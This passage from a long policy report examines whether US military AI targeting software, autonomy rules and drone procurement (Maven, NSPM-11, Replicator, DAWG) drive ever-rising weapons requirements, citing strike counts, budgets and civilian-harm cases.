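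The terms were a weak restraint on autonomous weapons because they bound only one supplier, and NSPM-11 weakens such terms further. It tells agencies to buy from several suppliers and to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, including when the company is a subcontractor. On its face, a single refusal would not be enough. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, but they must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The rule for keeping a supplier that restricts its software is thus stricter than the 2023 directive's rule for waiving the review of an autonomous weapon. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026)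 links the memorandum directly to the dispute.

### Congress and the United Nations

A secretary of defense can rewrite a directive alone but needs Congress to change a law. Senators Christopher Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on military AI in June 2026. One Senate bill on the subject, S. 4697, cites the June 2022 version of the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. If the bill became law, that reference would still be to the 2022 version even if the Pentagon issued a new strategy.

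A Senate committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate's version of the next defence authorisation act would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS points out that it doesn't explain what that would involve. Putting the phrase into law without defining it would protect the standard from repeal but still allow the military to interpret it loosely.

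The United Nations General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, when a resolution passed by 152 votes to 4. In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3. The United States supported both resolutions, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against another, which the Assembly's disarmament committee passed by 156 votes to 5. The resolutions are not binding. Countries have discussed possible limits for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons, but those talks work by consensus, so any major military power can block an agreement. START could remove aimpoints from the war plan because it limited both sides. No comparable agreement limits autonomy, so an American planner has to assume that opponents will use as much of it as they can.

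### Is autonomy now a level to raise each year?

The three tests for a ratchet are harder to apply here than to warheads, because the Pentagon has published no requirement for a given level of autonomy. The first test is whether the requirement rises without a rise in the threat, and the administration argues that the threat has risen. NSPM-11 describes competitors who deploy autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that American policy must take account of what adversaries are bringing to battle. Autonomy also has a plain military purpose, since a soldier can't confirm a target for a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming. But NSPM-11 gives no estimate of the threat that anyone could later check, as analysts checked the bomber and missile gaps.

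The second test is whether a requirement follows what can be built, and here there are some signs of a ratchet. The yearly review is tied to AI capabilities, which are improving fast, and not to any measure of need. The fiscal 2026 act also created a steering committee to prepare the Pentagon for advanced AI. Its chairmen are the deputy secretary, who grants waivers, and the vice chairman, who sits on every senior review. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which officials want in operation by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Like SAC, it would have a four-star commander and a mission that grows with one kind of weapon. But safety rules also have to follow technology, because a new model can fail in ways that older tests would not catch.

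The third test, whether the requirement stays up when the need falls, has to wait until the need has fallen.

NSPM-11 does not require the yearly review to loosen the directive. Reviewers could use it to add a reliability threshold, put an end date on waivers or respond to an accident within months, whereas the last full revision came after ten years. The nuclear plan was also revised regularly. For decades the revisions mostly added targets, but around 1990 they removed many.

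## 2017 to 2026: software that finds targets

The Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, falls outside the directive's senior review because a person still approves each attack. Maven, supplied by the data analysis company Palantir, gathers intelligence on one digital map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for them. In the 1950s, SAC's target lists could grow only as fast as intelligence officers found and described installations. Software does much of that work in minutes, so weapons requirements could rise faster if planners ask for a weapon for everything it finds.

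CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describe how a possible target moves through the system:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals supply data. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled images to recognise objects, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
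3. An analyst checks the box and turns it into a target record. Officers then remove targets they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest.
4. The software lists the aircraft or artillery units that could strike, and compares them by time, distance and fuel.
5. The chain of command approves the strike, and Maven can send the order straight to an artillery unit.
6. Analysts examine new images to judge the damage.

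Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven also contains large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions about the data and propose courses of action. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that the models speed up decisions but do not find the targets in the images. As a rough measure of how much the human role has shrunk, she says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers counted six points in the targeting cycle where a person took part. The software replaced people at three and left a person supervising at another. Commanders still made the final decision to strike.

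### From drone video to a budget line

Before Project Maven, American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, proposed using AI to search the footage, and a startup built a demonstration for $120,000 that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The Pentagon approved the project in April 2017, as Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. The team sent its first algorithms to Somalia that year, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them.

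The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing a later version in 2020 and put it to real use during the war in Ukraine. From 2022 the corps passed the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid saying that Americans were selecting Russian targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

Growth since then has been fast. The figures below come from Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024), CSIS, DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

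| Date | Users | Contract or status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Thousands, at five commands | $480 million over five years |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | |
| March 2026 | | Ordered to become a programme of record by the end of September |
| September 2026 | More than 100,000 | |

A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. An analyst at the watchdog group POGO told DefenseScoop that this status is as permanent as a Pentagon programme can get. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

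This growth seems to come more from user demand than from a requirement imposed from above. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who has studied Maven for years, thinks it spread because people like it, and doubts that it would have grown so quickly as a formal programme. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much Maven is used for targeting, since the command that manages military transport uses it too.

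### The numbers set for the software

Several numbers have become shorthand for what targeting software can do. One of them is a goal, and the others describe performance.

| Number | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour | Army leaders, as reported by Probasco | A hope for firing units after successful exercises |
| 20 people doing the work of 2,000 | Probasco | Exercises compared with a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war |
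| 5,000 targets a day, up from 1,000 | Manson | What Maven can process with and without language models |

The hourly goal covers decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to attack one. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, but a single commander who had to review every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Probasco describes the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour as something Army leaders hoped to reach because Maven had done so well in exercises. The corps had also wanted AI before it had a numerical goal. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This history fits the second test for a ratchet, in which the requirement follows what can be built. The goal could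 instead have come from the needs of a campaign, since an army facing 500 mobile launchers that each moved every half-hour would have to make 1,000 decisions an hour to judge every new position.

Kurilla judged the developers by how efficiently soldiers could process targets, and the officer in charge gave them goals instead of fixed requirements. The developers released a new version every 90 days and tried it in exercises. This method produced software that soldiers wanted, which the Pentagon's older requirements process often failed to do. But it rewarded faster targeting, and an exercise can't show whether striking more targets would help win a war.

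The staff comparison is weaker than it sounds. Probasco counted roughly 20 people in the Maven cell during exercises, but for the 2003 war she counted the more than 2,000 staff members who supported the older cell. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to an unnamed intelligence official in Manson's book. The daily totals, from GZERO Media (2026), count the targets the system could process, not those attacked.

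### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel was producing targets at high speed several years earlier. Its military has a system called the Gospel that recommends buildings to attack and another, Lavender, that rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that during the 2021 war in Gaza a machine had generated 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year in the past. The military says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, a little over 100 a day.

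The most detailed account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. A sample check found errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

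One officer recalled commanders shouting "bring us more targets". He said that one day, when there were too few, his unit lowered the score at which it would attack. If he was right, his unit was adjusting the supply of targets to keep the strikes going, much as SAC's planners found lower-priority targets for the weapons they had left.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. It gave no error rate or review time of its own. The officers were anonymous, and some may have wanted to distance themselves from the killing of civilians. But they had used the system themselves, and Kochavi had spoken publicly about how fast it was producing targets.

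### Strikes in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American strike counts come mostly from Central Command or the Pentagon. Israel National News reported the announcement of the 10,000th target, and Manson recalled the figure for day 10 in her interview with Bateman.

| Point in the war | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
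|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About day 10 | 6,000 | 560 |
| Late March, about day 26 | 10,000 | 250 |
| Day 38 | 13,000 | 250 |

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, dates the 13,000 targets to the first month. The Pentagon says the count covers 38 days, which fits the other counts better. Nobody outside the military has checked the totals, and a "target" could be anything from a single vehicle to part of a large base.

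Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But Manson pointed out that the first thousand strikes need not have been due to AI, and many of the targets were probably on lists planners had drawn up before the war. The pace then fell by about three-quarters while the software stayed the same. Over the 38 days, American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day, about a fifteenth of what Manson says Maven can process. Something other than the software's speed limited the strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft, weapons or targets worth hitting.

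On 11 March President Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target. American forces then struck roughly as many targets as they had before he spoke. His remark was hardly a military assessment, but it shows how little such a declaration limits a target list.

In July, after about two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper recommended stopping because the designated targets there were mostly exhausted and he saw no point in continuing, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). O'Connor goes too far in applying this to all of Iran. Cooper also said that a fifth of the targets designated for the earlier campaign remained unstruck, which would be about 3,250 if the 13,000 were the other four-fifths. He said striking them was a possible next step if Trump wanted to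 resume major operations.

General Chain had wanted a weapon for each of SAC's 10,000 targets. Cooper had software that could search for targets far faster than Chain's staff, yet he reported that a campaign had run out of useful ones. But planners had also been adding to the larger list. In May, EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran “Hit List”* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had prepared new targets, including underground sites and mobile launchers. Part of that list was a response to Iranian rebuilding, so it isn't clear evidence of a ratchet.

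By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### Errors and review times

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children died. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

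A Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), attributes the strike on an Iranian primary school to poor intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. American intelligence had identified the site as military years before. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The account is plausible but unconfirmed, because it is second-hand and relies on unnamed officials.

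If this account is accurate, the people using Maven thought it was checking something that it wasn't, and the computer vision did not mistake one object for another. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so developers don't build them.

Data on Maven's error rates are scarce. Kraus reports that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong, but that is weak evidence of how the software performs in 2026. Even a good model can produce mostly false detections when real targets are rare. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It correctly flags 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. Of its 189 detections, 99 are then false, and reviewers have to catch all 99. If the software scans five times as many vehicles and the staff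 stays the same size, reviewers have a fifth of the time for each detection.

An Army officer described his own reviewing to Manson as a rapid series of clicks on "accept", but one officer's account can't show what is typical. Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge whether vetting was adequate only if the military disclosed how long it spent on each decision and how many sources it used to check each target.

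### Do more targets mean more munitions?

The number of weapons a force needs is the number of targets multiplied by the average number of weapons per target. SAC's requirements rose partly because its list of targets kept growing. Targeting software could raise requirements for bombs, missiles and artillery shells in the same way, by finding more targets.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) give the clearest description of such a link in *Beyond Targeting*. Army units forecast their ammunition needs from the pace of operations, the enemy's situation and the list of planned targets, which Maven already holds. *Beyond Targeting* proposes extending the software so that it always has an up-to-date ammunition order ready for a commander to review, and warns that artillery units using Maven will otherwise run out of shells quickly. Adding targets would then automatically enlarge the draft order,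 but the order would draw on shells the Army already had and would not by itself make the Army buy more.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closer to discussing purchases in September 2026. After citing the 13,000 targets in 38 days, he asked whether American supply chains could support "that kind of sustained conflict" for months or years, and spoke of preparing for a 180-day fight. At the same pace, the United States would strike about 62,000 targets in 180 days and, at two weapons each, would need about 123,000 weapons. Stanley did not make this calculation, and he had good reason to worry about a long war, because the Pentagon has underestimated the length of wars before. But a planner who used the Iran pace as the standard would be basing the requirement on what the force had managed to strike. The enemy might not have 62,000 targets worth attacking,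 and the list in Iran seems to have held about 16,000.

Officials have documented an increase in demand for the targeting software and the computers to run it, but not for munitions. The Pentagon wants money for secure data centres, and its latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, according to Kraus. The nuclear mechanism would be at work if a service justified a larger order of bombs or missiles by the number of targets its software had found.

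Munitions shortages can also limit strikes. JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) cites press reports that Trump paused the bombing in July partly because munitions were running low and partly because the campaign was having less effect. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had warned privately that air defence interceptors were running short. That shortage would justify buying more interceptors, but the number needed depends on what Iran fires, not on how many targets Maven finds. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the military used unguided bombs against junior militants because guided ones were expensive and scarce. The military's long target list led it to use cheaper weapons, which put more civilians at risk.

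### Fewer weapons per target

Better identification could reduce the number of weapons needed per target. If a force knows exactly where a target is and what it is made of, it can choose a suitable weapon and aim it well. Cutting the weapons needed per target from four to two, as in the earlier damage expectancy example, would halve a munitions requirement if the target list stayed the same length. If the list doubled, the requirement would not change, and if it tripled, the force would need 50 percent more weapons than before.

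Software could also spare civilians by noticing people whom tired analysts miss. Google left the Maven project after employees protested in 2018. A member of the Maven team later blamed the company for delaying technology that might have prevented a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, though nobody can test that claim. By November 2026 Palantir was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

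The early record gives this hope little support. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. It also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his account. In Somalia, Trump had loosened the rules for air strikes months before Maven arrived, and that change alone could explain a rise in civilian deaths. Which strikes used Maven is still classified.

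Battlefield lists also differ from nuclear ones in how long a target stays on them. Air planners distinguish deliberate targets, which go through a planning cycle of about 72 hours, from dynamic ones, which appear unexpectedly and which a few aircraft on alert must handle. A mobile launcher drops off the list when it moves out of sight or is destroyed. An airfield in the SIOP stayed on the list year after year, and the United States had to keep a weapon ready for it. A list of fleeting targets creates a need for weapons only while a war lasts, unless planners base a peacetime stockpile on the wartime rate. Fixed sites are more like nuclear targets, and their entries can stay in a database long after the sites have changed, as apparently happened at Minab.

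## 2023 to 2026: how many drones to buy, and who decides

Drones are a better test of the ratchet than targeting software because officials have announced how many they want and have sometimes explained how they chose the number. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an effort to field "multiple thousands" of uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested a one-year budget of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had absorbed Replicator.

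### Where the quantities came from

Hicks wanted systems that were "attritable", or cheap enough to lose in large numbers. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history she wrote with her former speechwriter, Sherman, explains how her office settled on the quantity. In the summer of 2023 her staff were looking for one big project that would show the Pentagon could field new equipment quickly. They called it a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". Once the staff had chosen drones, analysts under Michael Horowitz, who was also responsible for the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, reviewed what the services had already budgeted for and judged how much could be ready within two years. Their work led to the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains".

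The choice of drones did meet a military need. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, had put such systems at the top of a list of what it wanted accelerated, and Hicks hoped they would offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. But the quantity came from what existing programmes could supply. Officials approved the commands' specific needs and picked the first drones only after the announcement. This took them about three months instead of the usual one to two years, partly because they settled questions on joint calls rather than passing memos between offices.

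In December 2025 the Pentagon asked industry for far more, over 300,000 small attack drones in about two years, under a roughly $1 billion programme called Drone Dominance. It planned to start with 30,000 drones from 12 companies at about $5,000 each and finish with 150,000 from five companies at about $2,300 each. The 300,000 figure was mainly a production target, since orders were meant to grow as prices fell and to create an American industry that could make drones cheaply. Hegseth's July 2025 order had also promised to arm combat units with low-cost drones, so the Pentagon had military users in mind. But in its announcement, the Pentagon did not derive the figure from the number of units or from a forecast of how many drones they would lose.

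The Air Force's figure for robotic wingmen, uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters, was a ratio. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, assumed two wingmen for each of 200 planned new fighters and 300 F-35s:

2 × (200 + 300) = 1,000

Kendall called the figure of 1,000 drones an assumption for planning bases, training and maintenance, not a decision to buy that many. He had also spoken of fighters controlling as many as five drones each, which would raise the total to 2,500 even if the enemy had not changed. A ratio makes some sense because a pilot can supervise only so many aircraft. But it also ties the number of drones to the number of crewed fighters, so a service that defends the size of its fighter fleet also raises its requirement for drones.

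| Quantity | Announced | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Multiple thousands" of drones (Replicator) | August 2023 | What existing programmes could deliver in two years |
| More than 300,000 small drones (Drone Dominance) | December 2025 | Orders that expand factories and lower prices |
| 1,000 robotic wingmen | March 2023 | Two for each of 500 fighters |

Any of these figures could be based on a classified war plan, and Replicator's planners certainly had a war with China in mind. Officials have also cited rivals' output. Hegseth's Department of War memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) justifies faster buying partly on the ground that adversaries together produce "millions of unmanned systems each year". It does not set a matching American number or specify how many of those systems are weapons.

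### What Replicator delivered

Replicator missed its target. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds of systems had been fielded by the summer of 2025. Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar figure. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was.

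People who ran the programme described it more favourably. Its former director, T.S. Allen, said the goal had been on track when he left a few months before the deadline (Maher 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Officials also told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides". Responsible Statecraft contrasted his claim with the lower delivery figure. These accounts mostly differ over what counts as success. Thousands of drones on contract would be an achievement for a programme that started without its own budget, but the stated goal was to field them.

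Few test results are public. The best-known failures involved drone boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had run into it. In an earlier test, a drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The Pentagon has not published a full list of Replicator's systems, so it is hard to tell whether these boats were part of Replicator or the Navy's own programmes. The Congressional Research Service raised doubts about whether the chosen systems could fly far enough for a Pacific war or cope with the weather there. The Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation in July 2024.

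Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator's larger aim was always to change how the Pentagon buys things, not only to buy drones. That may be a fair defence of the programme, but it weakens the case for treating the number of drones as a requirement. Officials chose a goal ambitious enough to rally the bureaucracy and modest enough to reach in two years, and neither consideration establishes how many drones a commander would need.

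### A request for $54.6 billion

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The regular budget included $1 billion of the request, and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority.

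Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the money was put there because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit it, the increase was meant to be a one-time addition, and the technology was changing quickly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, said most of it would pay for developing new capabilities, and that the Pentagon was not choosing one design to buy forever. This flexibility is sensible for drones, which can become obsolete within months when an enemy learns to jam them. But it also means the Pentagon asked Congress for the money without providing a list of quantities to judge the request by.

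The $54.6 billion is hard to explain by small drones alone. At $5,000 each, it would buy almost 11 million of them, more than 30 times the Drone Dominance target. Much of the money must therefore be for larger systems, software and testing, which officials described only in broad terms.

Some of DAWG's work was already under way. Replicator had built on existing service programmes, and its known funding totalled about $1 billion over three years: a $300 million transfer requested for 2023, $200 million appropriated for 2024 and $500 million requested for 2025. If DAWG continued all of that work at $500 million a year and also took over the entire Drone Dominance budget, the two would make up less than 3 percent of its request. The rest looks like new money, unless the Pentagon also moved other service programmes into DAWG's budget. The Pentagon had little need to take money from the services,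 because its total request was 44 percent higher than the year before.

The growth may be smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told senators in March that DAWG was already using money from the 2025 reconciliation law (Marks 2026, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*). If the $225.9 million leaves that money out, DAWG had more to spend in 2026 than the comparison shows. The Pentagon may not have known the full extent of its drone spending. In June, Hegseth gave a new portfolio manager 90 days from appointment to identify all the existing programmes in the portfolio and their costs.

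### What Congress has done

Congress authorises defence programmes in one law and provides the money in another. By September the main bills all included the regular budget's $1 billion, but none could provide the other $53.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Regular funding for DAWG |
|---|---|---|
| April | Pentagon request | $1 billion |
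| 15 June | Senate Armed Services Committee's authorisation bill | $1 billion, with limits on its use |
| 26 June | House Appropriations Committee's spending bill | $1 billion |
| 22 July | Authorisation bill passed by the House | $1 billion |
| November | Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill | An additional $3 billion |

The Senate authorisation bill would restrict DAWG's funds and the secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submitted overdue reports that earlier laws required. This would do little to limit how many drones the Pentagon buys, but it could force the Pentagon to release information. Members of Congress had complained that they could not learn enough about Replicator to judge it.

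Senate appropriators were already questioning the reconciliation bill's prospects in June (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In October, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through it for drones and robotic systems (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" and that a smaller one would have to cover the budget shortfall from operations in Venezuela and Iran (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Christopher Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said on 23 November that Congress had run out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

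The Senate's spending bill would replace a small part of the lost money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes the $3 billion for DAWG as additional regular funding, spread across the services. If it comes on top of the original $1 billion, DAWG's work would get about $4 billion, which is 7 percent of the request but almost 18 times the 2026 figure. Neither the spending bill nor the authorisation bill appears to have become law by early December, so these amounts could change.

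Congress has therefore held DAWG's budget far below the request, though it did not find that the Pentagon needed fewer drones. The reconciliation money was held up by a lack of time and by competing costs, and Senate appropriators also objected to relying on one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in factories when they expect steady orders, which one-time money can't guarantee. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. The committee's plan would give DAWG much less in 2027 but make its budget more permanent by providing regular funding, which agencies usually use as the base for their next request.

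### From a portfolio manager to a new command

While Congress was considering the money, the Pentagon was changing who would control it. On 29 June Hegseth created a portfolio manager position for unmanned systems that reports directly to the deputy secretary. Also in June, a Senate committee proposed a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

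The manager has unusually broad powers over small and medium aerial drones, most drone boats, ground robots, swarming software and defences against drones. The manager develops and refines requirements, directs the services' purchases, can order changes to their budget requests and decides when a system is ready for mass production. DAWG now works under the manager's direction. The largest existing programmes and the biggest classes of drone aircraft are exempt. The second exemption leaves the wingmen with the Air Force, although the manager's authority over autonomy software could still affect them.

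The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, would go further. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The command is to have "service-like authorities". Owen West, who had run the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, leads Project Agincourt, the team preparing it. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

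Vincent reported on 2 December that a memo of 30 November had set the next deadlines. Project Agincourt was to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, the Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to begin work by 1 October. Under the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. Congress could still withhold money, and the start-up funds were to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

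The JSTPS, the joint staff that wrote the nuclear war plan from 1960, had a narrower job.

| Task | Nuclear weapons under the first SIOP | Small drones since June 2026 | Autonomous Warfare Command, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes requirements | The services and commands, including SAC | The portfolio manager, with the services | Not settled, but probably the command |
| Who buys | The services and the Atomic Energy Commission | The services, as the manager directs | The command, if it gets service-like powers |
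| Who checks | The Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense | The manager oversees tests, and the deputy secretary settles budget disputes | Not settled |
| Who would use the weapons | SAC and other commands | Other commands | The command and its service components |

The JSTPS could influence purchases only indirectly, whereas the portfolio manager can direct them. But the manager does not command forces, and so lacks the motive SAC had to enlarge its own fleet. The new command could both direct purchases and command forces. This need not lead to runaway growth, since Special Operations Command has long written requirements and bought equipment for its own troops without becoming a large share of the defence budget. Growth may depend largely on whether the new command equips a limited set of troops or has a general mission to spread drones through the whole force.

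Fewer people may be able to question the numbers. The portfolio manager oversees operational testing, sets safety standards, decides what information about the drones is secret and leads discussions with Congress about the programmes. The policy office must also consult the manager about changes to the rules on autonomy, so an official whose job is to field drones quickly would have a say in revising Directive 3000.09. Hegseth's memorandum includes some restraints. The manager can stop the fielding of a system that isn't ready, must report monthly to the deputy secretary, and works with a board that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries. Those secretaries may be the toughest critics, as the Navy was in 1960, because money for the portfolio could come from their own programmes.

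Now that JCIDS is gone, concentrating authority in one office that sees every drone programme may also be the best chance of catching duplication like that of the Warrior and the Predator.

### Services that did not want drones

The services have often asked for fewer drones, which doesn't fit a simple ratchet in which they always ask for more. Robert Gates, secretary of defense from 2006 to 2011, recalled that he could not understand why it was so hard to persuade the Air Force's leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in its future. He wanted more of these drones to watch insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American commanders were short of surveillance.

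The Navy had a similar experience with a drone for its aircraft carriers. Early plans were for an aircraft that could find and strike targets in defended airspace. After more than a decade of argument, the Navy turned it into the MQ-25, a tanker that refuels crewed fighters. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that this may have been the wisest course for the programme, but they also cite analysts who saw it as a bureaucracy resisting a threat to the status quo.

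*The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2024), by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, argues that beliefs helped determine which drones the United States bought, and that neither technology nor the enemy dictated the choice. These beliefs included faith in a coming revolution in warfare, the wish to protect American troops and each service's idea of what it is for. Influential advocates worked these ideas into the budget. On this view, a drone has the best chance of being funded when it fits a service's identity or has a powerful supporter outside the service. The wingman fits the Air Force's identity well because it makes fighter pilots more useful, and the carrier tanker does the same for naval aviators.

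This fits Halperin's argument that a service fights hardest for its essence. It also suggests that for years bureaucracy may have held drone requirements below what commanders needed. Hicks expected resistance and kept Replicator secret until the speech announcing it. Her staff had consulted some of the services' drone experts, but they sent the full text of the speech to the service secretaries' offices only the evening before. At the first planning meeting a month later, one service wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with its other plans.

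The new command could change these incentives. Its officers would owe their promotions to drones, much as SAC's owed theirs to bombers, and Hegseth is also creating career paths for "autonomous warfighters". If the services have been too slow, that is a good reason to create such a group of officers. But they would also be a permanent constituency for drones, which have mostly lacked one.

### Evidence of need from Ukraine and China

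The war in Ukraine is the strongest evidence that armies need drones in very large numbers. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in February 2025 that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, failed to reach their targets. The table uses the damage expectancy formula to show how such failure rates raise the number of drones required. It assumes that failures are independent and that any drone that arrives destroys its target.

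| Share of drones that arrive | Drones needed for a 90% chance | Cost at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | $25,000 |
| 30% | 7 | $35,000 |
| 20% | 11 | $55,000 |

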